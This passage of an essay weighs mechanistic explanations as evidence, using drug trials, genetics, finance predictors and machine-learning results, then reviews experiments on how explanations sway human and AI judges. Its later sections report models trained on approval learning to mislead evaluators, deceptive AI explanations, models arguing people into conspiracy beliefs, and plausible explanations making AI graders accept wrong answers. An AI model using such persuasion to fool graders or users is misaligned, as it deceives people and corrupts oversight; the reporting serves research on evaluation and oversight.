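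To judge whether such a chain explains a rare event, they compare its probability with how likely the event was beforehand:

explanation score = 1 − log P(chain | starting cause) / log P(event)

The score is 1 if the starting cause makes the whole chain certain, and 0 if the chain is no more likely than the event was to begin with. The model's estimate of the prior chance of long-term homelessness was 0.0005, which gives a score of about 0.29. The weak step was from eviction to having no family support, since losing a flat doesn't explain why a man's parents are dead or why his sibling has cut him off. A reader could easily miss this because every event in the story is believable. Haghighat and Janzing also show that a chain can score badly even if each event strongly explains the next. Even a high score wouldn't prove the story true, because the assumed causal links or probabilities could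 be wrong.

Some details do raise the probability of an account, because they report evidence instead of adding assumptions. A listener who is told that pupils became more fluent should be more confident of it after hearing that a trusted outside examiner timed them at 100 words a minute, up from 90. An unsupported detail can still become useful if it is specific enough to test. The philosopher Colin Howson made a related point about theories with an adjustable number. Once the number is fixed to match the data, the specific version is less probable than the general theory, because it claims more. It also rules out more results, so new data can refute it more easily.

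## How claims backed by a mechanism fared when they were tested

Estimating the probabilities in Bayes' theorem from data requires a record of many claims, the kind of mechanism offered for each, and which claims later turned out to be right. Drug developers and finance researchers have records that come close to this. Other fields mostly have single cases, which people retell because they ended badly or surprisingly, so these cases can show how a credible mechanism goes wrong but not how often that happens.

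### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system, and many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes Howick's version of the reasoning that followed. Extra beats reduce how much blood the heart pumps, and they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that is fatal within minutes if untreated. Survivors with many extra beats died suddenly more often than other survivors, so a drug that suppressed the beats should have saved lives.

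There was good evidence that the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which one intravenous dose of flecainide abolished the extra beats in all 35 patients for between an hour and a day. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people who already had heart disease.

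The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented sudden death. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that their hearts pumped out no more than 55% of the blood in the left ventricle at each beat, and that the trial excluded people with long or very fast runs of abnormal beats. The researchers first tried each patient on one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), then randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Suppression, the first step of the mechanism, had therefore already happened in every patient they compared.

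In 1989 an interim analysis showed more deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide than among those on placebo, and the researchers stopped both drugs. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
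| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

On these figures, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, 2.4 times the rate of 3.5% on placebo. Reviews such as *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* give ratios of 2.5 for all deaths and 3.6 for deaths from arrhythmia, but those come from the interim analysis. The final counts give 2.4 and 2.6. The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who weren't taking it.

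The drugs improved the score by suppressing extra heartbeats, but they increased deaths. Patients on the drugs had arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart about as often as the other patients, but these events were more often fatal. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scars and to areas of muscle that were still short of blood. That explanation is post hoc, though it fits the earlier safety data. The extra beats may also have been mainly a sign of damage, in which case suppressing them would not have reduced the danger.

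Holman thinks this case is a better example of sponsorship bias than of its usual lesson, that doctors should trust trials over mechanisms. He objects that the usual version leaves out the financial interests of the drugs' makers. He has a point about the evidence, because by 1985 there was reason to think that flecainide could both suppress arrhythmias and cause them. The argument for using it therefore already failed Howick's condition that the reasoner must know the net effect. But nobody could have worked out from the mechanisms alone which effect was larger, and it took a trial to show it.

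### Candidate genes for depression

Before whole-genome scans became cheap, psychiatric geneticists usually chose a single gene whose biology suggested a link with an illness, then compared that gene in patients and healthy people. For depression, they often chose *SLC6A4*, the gene for the serotonin transporter. The transporter clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and common antidepressants block it. People carry a longer or a shorter version of a stretch of DNA that affects how much transporter their cells make. Laboratory work supported several parts of this proposed mechanism, which made it far better than most.

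By 2013 a search for articles on genetic association and major depression returned more than 1,500 results, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but their findings seldom agreed. Of the 26 genes covered by meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, seven had at least one significant result.

In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, each in at least ten papers, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants researchers had favoured affected depression, either alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*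 applied the candidate-gene approach to a different signalling system in the brain and also found that individual genes had tiny effects.

Small samples explain much of the earlier success. One meta-analysis of a serotonin receptor gene pooled seven studies with a total of 768 patients. It had about a 6% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed nearly 56,000 patients for an 80% chance. If 20 of 200 plausible genes have an effect, and each gene is tested once with a 10% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, the tests will produce on average two true findings and nine false ones. The real position was worse, because researchers could choose among several outcomes and several ways to measure stress. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (June 2026) notes that such studies tended to report large effects from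 modest samples, whereas the risk of depression is now known to be spread over a great many genes with very small effects.

### Genetic support for drugs

Nearly every new drug comes with a proposed mechanism. The drug acts on a particular protein, and changing what that protein does should relieve a disease. Yet only about 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. A drug nearly always needs a plausible mechanism to enter trials, so having one doesn't distinguish the drugs that succeed from those that fail.

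Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, asked whether human genetics can. They took a commercial database of drug development and kept the single-drug programmes added since 2000 that named both a human gene and a disease. This gave them 29,476 pairs of a gene and a disease. A pair had genetic support if geneticists had linked variation in the same gene to the same disease or a very similar one, as 2,166 pairs did. They then calculated

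relative success = (share of supported pairs that succeed) ÷ (share of unsupported pairs that succeed)

Drug programmes with evidence for their mechanism were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from first trials in people to launch. If 10% of unsupported programmes succeed, 26% of supported ones do, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. This support is useful evidence, but nearly three quarters of the supported programmes would still fail.

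The ratio was 3.7 for Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene. These are the diseases for which geneticists can be surest that they have the right gene. Genome-wide studies often leave several nearby genes as candidates, and in these studies the ratio rose with confidence in the choice of gene. The ratio didn't depend noticeably on how strongly the gene affected the disease. The advantage was largest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works.

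Most of this evidence is retrospective. Geneticists usually found the link after the drug programme had begun, so a successful drug could have prompted the research that was later counted as support for it. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises this worry about an earlier estimate of about 2, but answers that the ratio was still 1.8 for genome-wide studies alone, which are much less likely to follow known biology. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* considers it unclear how much genetics will improve the odds of new programmes. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) gives the best reply, because it tested whether existing genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for Mendelian diseases. The advantage is probably real, but its size for a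 new programme is less certain than the figure of 2.6 suggests.

The ratio can be high even when most genetic links haven't led to drugs. In type 2 diabetes, launched drugs target 4 of the 19 genes behind Mendelian forms of the disease (21%), but only 2 of the 645 genes that genome-wide studies have linked to it since 2020 (0.3%).

### Why one kind of genetic evidence failed and the other helped

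The gene *SLC6A4* appears in both records. Minikel and colleagues list it among the 42 genes whose proteins are targets of drugs with ten or more approved uses. Drugs that block the transporter it encodes reached the market, although Border and colleagues could not show that the gene's common variants affect who becomes depressed. These findings are compatible because an inherited variant may alter a protein only slightly, while a drug can block it almost completely. This difference is probably also why the size of a gene's effect is of so little use to drug developers.

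The two differ in how people came to believe in the link. Candidate-gene researchers started with a plausible story about brain chemistry and used the usual significance threshold, which a variant with no effect passes about 1 time in 20. Genome-wide studies start with no preferred gene and test very many variants, so they require a p-value below 0.00000005, a threshold a million times stricter. A parent also passes on one of two copies of each gene more or less at random, which protects against much, though not all, of the confounding in other observational studies. By the time a drug developer picks up such a link, there is already evidence of mechanism, in the form of data from people with the disease suggesting that altering the gene alters the disease. Most drugs fail because altering their target turns out not to do this.

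### Stock-return predictors with and without a theory

Nearly every drug programme is based on a claimed mechanism, so researchers can use the drug record only to compare better-supported claims with worse-supported ones. In finance, they can also study claims that have no mechanism. Researchers have published more than 200 company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. For example, companies that have recently invested heavily tend to have lower returns afterwards. To test a predictor, researchers use it to rank shares, then calculate what an investor would have earned by buying the top tenth and betting against the bottom tenth. The score is the average past return, but investors want a return that lasts.

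In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022, revised several times), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann compared published predictors with ones that a computer found without any theory. They started with 212 published predictors and kept 173, after dropping those that reproduced poorly or had too little later data and limiting each paper to two. For comparison, they mechanically combined 242 items, almost all from company accounts, into 29,315 ratios and scaled changes. For each published predictor, they selected every ratio or change whose average return over the years the original study covered was more than twice its standard error (a t-statistic above 2). Usually about 6,000 qualified. They then scaled each average return from those years to 1% a month and compared returns in the years that followed.

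Published predictors kept 53% of their original return, and mined ones kept 51%.

This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much an explanation adds to the evidence from a score. Both groups had passed the same kind of test on the same years of data, so their scores were roughly equally strong. Matching them more strictly on returns and t-statistics made little difference. The later years serve as a held-out test because no author could have seen them. If experts' reasons for believing in a predictor had much to do with whether it would last, the published group should have done clearly better in those years.

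But publication isn't the same as having an explanation, and about a fifth of the published predictors had none. Chen and colleagues therefore read each paper and sorted the predictors by what the original researchers had argued:

- Risk (34 predictors): the shares pay more because they do badly when times are bad, and investors want compensation for that.
- Mispricing (105 predictors): investors make mistakes.
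- Agnostic (34 predictors): the paper takes no side or offers no explanation.

Mispricing may disappear once investors read about it, so a fall in returns doesn't prove that the original result was luck. A return that compensates for risk should survive publication, so the risk-based predictors are the fairest test of theory. Their returns fell by 66%, compared with 43% for the rest, although the difference was only about one and a half standard errors.

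Mathematical rigour didn't help either. Only 24 of the predictors had a formal model, and on average, the more elaborate the model, the less of the return persisted. The economist Selale Tuzel argued that companies with a lot of real estate are riskier, and supported this with a detailed model of the economy that matched many features of US data. After her sample ended in 2005, the predictor returned 0.08% a month. Only six predictors had models of this sort, so the trend could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the benefit many economists expected.

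In the December 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues report that only the agnostic research shows signs of doing better than data mining. Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, puts the difference at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure of returns, and concludes that less theory is better. That conclusion goes too far, because many agnostic predictors rely on past share prices, which the mined accounting ratios leave out, and some of those predictors happen to have lasted well.

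### The case for theory in finance

The economist Campbell Harvey has given the best-known argument on the other side. In 2016, he, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu pointed out that researchers had tried hundreds of predictors, so many would pass the usual test by luck. They proposed requiring a t-statistic above 3 for a new predictor, but said the threshold could be lower for one derived from theory than for one found by searching, because theory limits how many things a researcher can try.

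Harvey also suggested building portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, where there should be nothing to find. Chen and colleagues built 3,160 of these portfolios, and the ones that had done well in the past earned about nothing afterwards. They had also searched nearly ten times as many accounting ratios, and half of the returns found that way persisted afterwards.

A simplified version of their model explains why. Suppose

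past return = lasting part + luck

and both parts vary normally around zero across the pool of candidates, with variances V and L. The share of a high past return that one should expect to last is then

V / (V + L)

Half of the return lasts if the two variances are equal, and none lasts if the pool contains only luck, because V is then zero. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. If half the variation among the results of the 20 reading programmes had been real, the winner would have kept about half its gain instead of none.

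So a theory can help by steering researchers towards a better pool of candidates, but not merely by making the pool smaller. Plausibility is therefore still of some use. Someone who mines accounts instead of ticker symbols is already using a rough theory that a company's accounts are related to its prospects. The finance record suggests that this rough judgement helped a great deal, with little gained from the elaborate explanations added to it.

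Marcos López de Prado, a researcher and fund manager, argues in *Causal Factor Investing* (2023) that finance papers mostly report associations and rarely state which variable causes which. Without that, researchers can't know what to control for. Leaving out a confounder can produce a link that isn't causal, and so can controlling for something that the predictor and the return both affect. He wants researchers to state a causal mechanism and test its separate implications. Few of the published theories met that standard, which would explain why they did so badly. But he doesn't show that predictors chosen his way last longer, which would take a record like the one Chen and colleagues built. Language models can now write whole finance papers around mined predictors, so a theory that nobody has tested separately is even weaker evidence that a predictor is real.

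### Batch normalisation

In machine learning, a method can produce a real gain even when the explanation for it is wrong. As the early layers of a neural network learn, the inputs to its later layers keep changing. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy proposed that this change, which they called internal covariate shift, slows training. They introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer so that they have a steady average and spread over each small batch of examples. With it, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Engineers widely adopted the method, and textbooks included the explanation.

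In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added random noise after the normalised layers and changed the noise at every step, so that the inputs shifted more than in a network without batch normalisation. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed the benefit. The noisy networks still trained about as well as normalised networks without noise, and better than unnormalised ones. The researchers also measured how much each layer's learning signal changed when the earlier layers were updated, and found that batch normalisation often didn't reduce this change. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the network's settings change, so that training can safely take larger steps.

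Nobody had to give up batch normalisation, because engineers had measured the gain directly on many networks and held-out images. Their confidence in it never depended on the explanation that it reduces internal covariate shift. But that explanation could mislead people who tried to improve on the method by reducing the shift further.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A more recent gain is still disputed, and in this case the explanation does affect whether it is real. Developers often train a language model on mathematics by rewarding it when a checker marks its answer correct. If its score then rises, the obvious explanation is that the model learned from the correct answers. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards.

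A Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points after a training procedure that could teach it nothing about mathematics. That gain was about three quarters as large as the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, reports that models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

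Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards brought out an ability the model already had. The training method limits, or clips, how far a single step can change the model's behaviour. The pushes from random rewards should cancel out, but by their account clipping leaves a slight bias towards whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing computer code, which suited the problems, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90% after training.

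*Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) offers another explanation and reports evidence that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards raised accuracy steadily. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

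*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by comparing older and newer tests. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, accuracy improved only marginally, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests the model had learned to format its answers correctly, which probably explains part of the gain, alongside memorisation.

These explanations are partly compatible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes between where an improved answer comes from and how training makes the model more likely to give it. The model could have memorised the answers, and clipping could have made it more likely to produce them. But some explanations conflict directly. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, finds gains in models outside the Qwen family, and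 attributes them to the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another group that attributes the apparent gains to the way researchers ran the evaluations and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

As of October 2026 the dispute is unresolved, mainly because the groups used different models, prompts and clipping settings. For this one model on MATH-500, contamination looks like the best explanation for most of the gain, since it accounts for both the completed problems and the poor results on new ones. It can't easily explain gains in models that hadn't seen the test, if those gains hold up.

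The random rewards also served as a negative control for other research. Someone who invented a new reward, tried it on this model and saw MATH-500 rise by 20 points would have had a mechanism to explain the gain, and might have found it convincing, even though random rewards would have produced the same rise without that mechanism.

### Comparing the records

Claims about mechanisms did best when data unrelated to the gain supported them. Geneticists studied people who had mostly never taken the drug in question, so the drug's success couldn't have shaped the basic biology they measured. In finance, researchers usually wrote the theory knowing that the predictor had worked, and the theory added little or nothing to the evidence that the gain was real.

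It also mattered which step of the mechanism the evidence supported. Doctors had excellent evidence that flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, but much weaker evidence that suppressing them would keep people alive. A genetic link to a disease bears on the last step, from the protein to the illness, and it was stronger evidence when geneticists were surer they had the right gene. By contrast, the candidate genes failed even though they fit well with existing knowledge, and the real-estate predictor failed despite a detailed mathematical model.

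These results shouldn't be combined into one success rate. The heart trial, batch normalisation and the random rewards are famous because they surprised people, so counting them doesn't show how often mechanisms fail. Border and colleagues tested whether the mechanism claims were true, not whether a gain was real. Only the drug and finance records have proper comparison groups, and they measure different things. The ratio of 2.6 compares the chances of launching a drug, while 53% and 51% are the shares of a return that survived. A return can also fade because investors have read about it, while publishing a disease's mechanism doesn't change the disease.

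## Experiments on how explanations sway human and AI judges

Economists expected theories to show which stock-return predictors would last, but the theories helped little. Psychologists have long studied why people find explanations convincing, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on AI systems that judge answers. An explanation can make a judge accept more claims without helping the judge tell true claims from false ones, so the most useful experiments measure both effects.

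### Why people find mechanisms convincing

In *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues (1995) asked people what they would want to know to find the cause of an event, such as a car accident. Participants mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether the driver had been drinking, rather than about correlations, such as whether other drivers had crashed on the same road. In the last of the four experiments, participants received conflicting evidence that was equally strong as correlations. Evidence that included a statement of a mechanism influenced them significantly more. This is often sensible, because people already know a lot about drink and driving. But the experiment also shows that merely stating a mechanism can make evidence more persuasive.

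Beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, especially once people have explained them. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross (1980) gave people case histories of two firefighters. Some participants read that the risk-taker was the successful one, and others read that the cautious one was. Some then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Either version is easy to explain, since a risk-taker acts fast and a cautious person avoids fatal mistakes. The researchers later told some participants that the case histories were invented. These participants still tended to believe the pattern, and those who had written an explanation kept more of their belief. A school that has explained its 8-point gain might go on believing in its reading programme after learning that someone had added up the scores wrongly.

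Explaining something can also reduce confidence. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how each one worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, though they were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The result is compatible with the firefighter study, in which participants became more confident that a pattern was real. People who find they can't explain a zip lose confidence in their understanding of the mechanism but still believe that zips work.

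Irrelevant details can make a poor explanation more satisfying. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that merely restated the finding. They then added a sentence about the brain that had no bearing on the logic. This raised the average rating that 81 novices gave the bad explanations from below zero to slightly above it, on a scale from −3 to +3. It also raised the bad explanations' ratings among 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts.

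Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments of this kind in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* and found a small effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was larger for text than for brain images, and larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. People may therefore find an explanation more satisfying without changing their decision as much.

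### Explanations written by AI

Language models can produce explanations for almost any claim. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a standard method to train models on human approval, then asked people to check the models' answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Because the training changed both the answers and the arguments for them, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

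In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues showed 589 people news headlines that an AI system labelled true or false, sometimes with an explanation. A wrong label changed people's beliefs more when it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps partly because honest ones often tell people what they already think, which leaves little room for them to change their minds. But participants found explanations less credible if the stated reason didn't logically support the label.

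In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that weren't meant to deceive and simply supported whatever a model had predicted. They asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some people also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

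The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who read a neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse those cases separately, so this finding is weaker evidence than the rest. Extreme persuasion seems to have worked less well than the neutral style, perhaps because people noticed it.

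Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed the theory with a model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

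With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories then lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Arguing for them still raised belief by 4.6 points, although an automated fact-checker rated only 5.9% of the model's relevant claims as false.

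The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations. In those conversations, it often presented facts against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking each statement in an explanation is not enough. For example, a school could truthfully report that its pupils read aloud every day and now read faster, but leave out the worksheets that taught them the test's format.

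Participants could still be corrected. In an experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The firefighter participants kept more of their belief when they learned that their evidence was invented. This may be because they had written their own explanations and received nothing to replace them, whereas the second conversation offered opposing arguments.

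True conclusions also had some advantages. In the same experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at an average of 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for those against, so an argument's perceived strength was a poor guide to whether its conclusion was true.

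### How explanations lowered AI judges' standards

Developers now use AI models to grade other models' answers, both in tests and in training. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether explanations mislead these judges. Its benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges, each a separate run of an AI model, then saw the picture, the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

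A plain explanation was a paragraph of 80 to 100 words on why the answer was right. Other versions used the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer, or rewrote that reasoning with one of 41 persuasion techniques. For comparison, one control used generic text about having examined the image carefully, and another used reasoning borrowed from a different question in the same field. These are the averages for the 14 judges:

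| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion (c) | Change in discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

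A plain explanation made judges less likely to reject wrong answers, lowering the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7%. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time with generic text.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates a judge's willingness to accept answers from its ability to tell them apart. Imagine that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness. Correct answers tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, so the judge needs a cut-off above which it accepts. The distance between the two groups is d′, and the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them is c. If z converts a percentage into a position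 on a standard bell curve,

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Without explanations, the average rates give a d′ of −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With plain explanations, d′ is −0.53 − (−1.15), or about 0.61, and c is −0.84. d′ barely changed, so the judges told answers apart about as well as before, but the lower c means they accepted answers more readily. The table's figures differ slightly because it averages the changes for individual judges.

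The evidence that judges used a lower cut-off is stronger than the evidence that their discrimination stayed the same. Under plain explanations, the 95% interval for the change in c runs from −0.50 to −0.29, while the interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Since d′ started near 0.54, discrimination could have improved or worsened noticeably. The method also can't show whether the judges moved their cut-off or the explanations made every answer seem more correct by the same amount, because either would produce the same figures.

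Judges' greater readiness to accept answers matters most when the score is the share of answers they accept. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. At the average rates, the judges would accept about 77 of the correct answers and 58 of the wrong ones without explanations, and about 87 and 70 with plain explanations. The model's score would rise from 67% to 79%, although half of its answers are correct in both cases. A developer who saw this rise after teaching the model to explain itself could easily mistake it for an improvement in the model's ability.

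The judges caught fewer wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

The controls show that the judges were influenced by text that supported the specific answer they were judging, whether or not the picture supported it. Generic text made them slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation didn't make them more lenient. Reasoning from another question made all 14 judges stricter, and they then rejected more than half of the correct answers.

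Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not accept answers more readily. The content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with both plausible explanations and generic text. It also reacted least to reasoning from another question. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With plain explanations, it rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of correct ones, down from 22.6%. Its d′ rose by 0.50, but generic text raised it by 0.29, so much of the improvement may not have come from the explanations' content. On separate questions about objects in pictures, explanations misled it too.

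Persuasive explanations somewhat misled judges even on questions they could usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without explanations and about 77% with persuasive ones. On the questions about objects, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain one, and 50.3% when the researchers also added apparent visual evidence by drawing a red box around the object that the wrong answer named.

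Telling ten of the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, compared with showing them persuasive explanations without that instruction. This instruction helped Gemma 3-12B a great deal but did not help InternVL3.5-8B. Telling judges to work out their own answer first helped about half as much on average.

These results may not apply to the strongest current models. The researchers ran the judges at the lowest reasoning settings available, and developers have since released more capable models. Queen and Zou (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Only three of the ten findings about models as judges and raters had persisted or grown stronger. The effect of explanations could fade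 too, so anyone who relies on an AI judge should test it on right and wrong answers, with and without explanations.

### Judging research proposals

Judging whether a piece of research is worth doing is harder than checking an answer against a picture. A research proposal explains why something should work before anyone has results, so its readers have to rely largely on plausibility. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced researchers at this task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other.

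Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

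Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their results by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison. For proposals written in response to different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

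The benchmark measures agreement, not whether the proposals would have succeeded. Researchers who share a background might all favour the same attractive but mistaken idea. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which suggests that a single expert's quick opinion that a proposal sounds promising is weak evidence.

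Experts can still judge an idea separately from how well it is presented. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers compared AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. If the reviewers had judged mainly by presentation, the gaps on these two measures should have been more similar.

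### When explanations help a judge

Explanations help judges most when they contain information that the judge lacks and can check. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI models that had read it argued for different answers. The models could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. A single adviser, equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer, helped less. In JUPE, by contrast, the judge could already see the picture, and each answer had only an advocate.

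The evidence on ordinary AI explanations is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that found explanations usually didn't improve people's decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. They also cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at an art festival, where explanations helped visitors decide which mushrooms were safe to pick. In another of their own experiments, Marusich and colleagues found that it helped people to be told how uncertain a prediction was. People can use that information to judge when to be cautious, whereas a fluent argument can accompany a bad prediction as easily as a good one.

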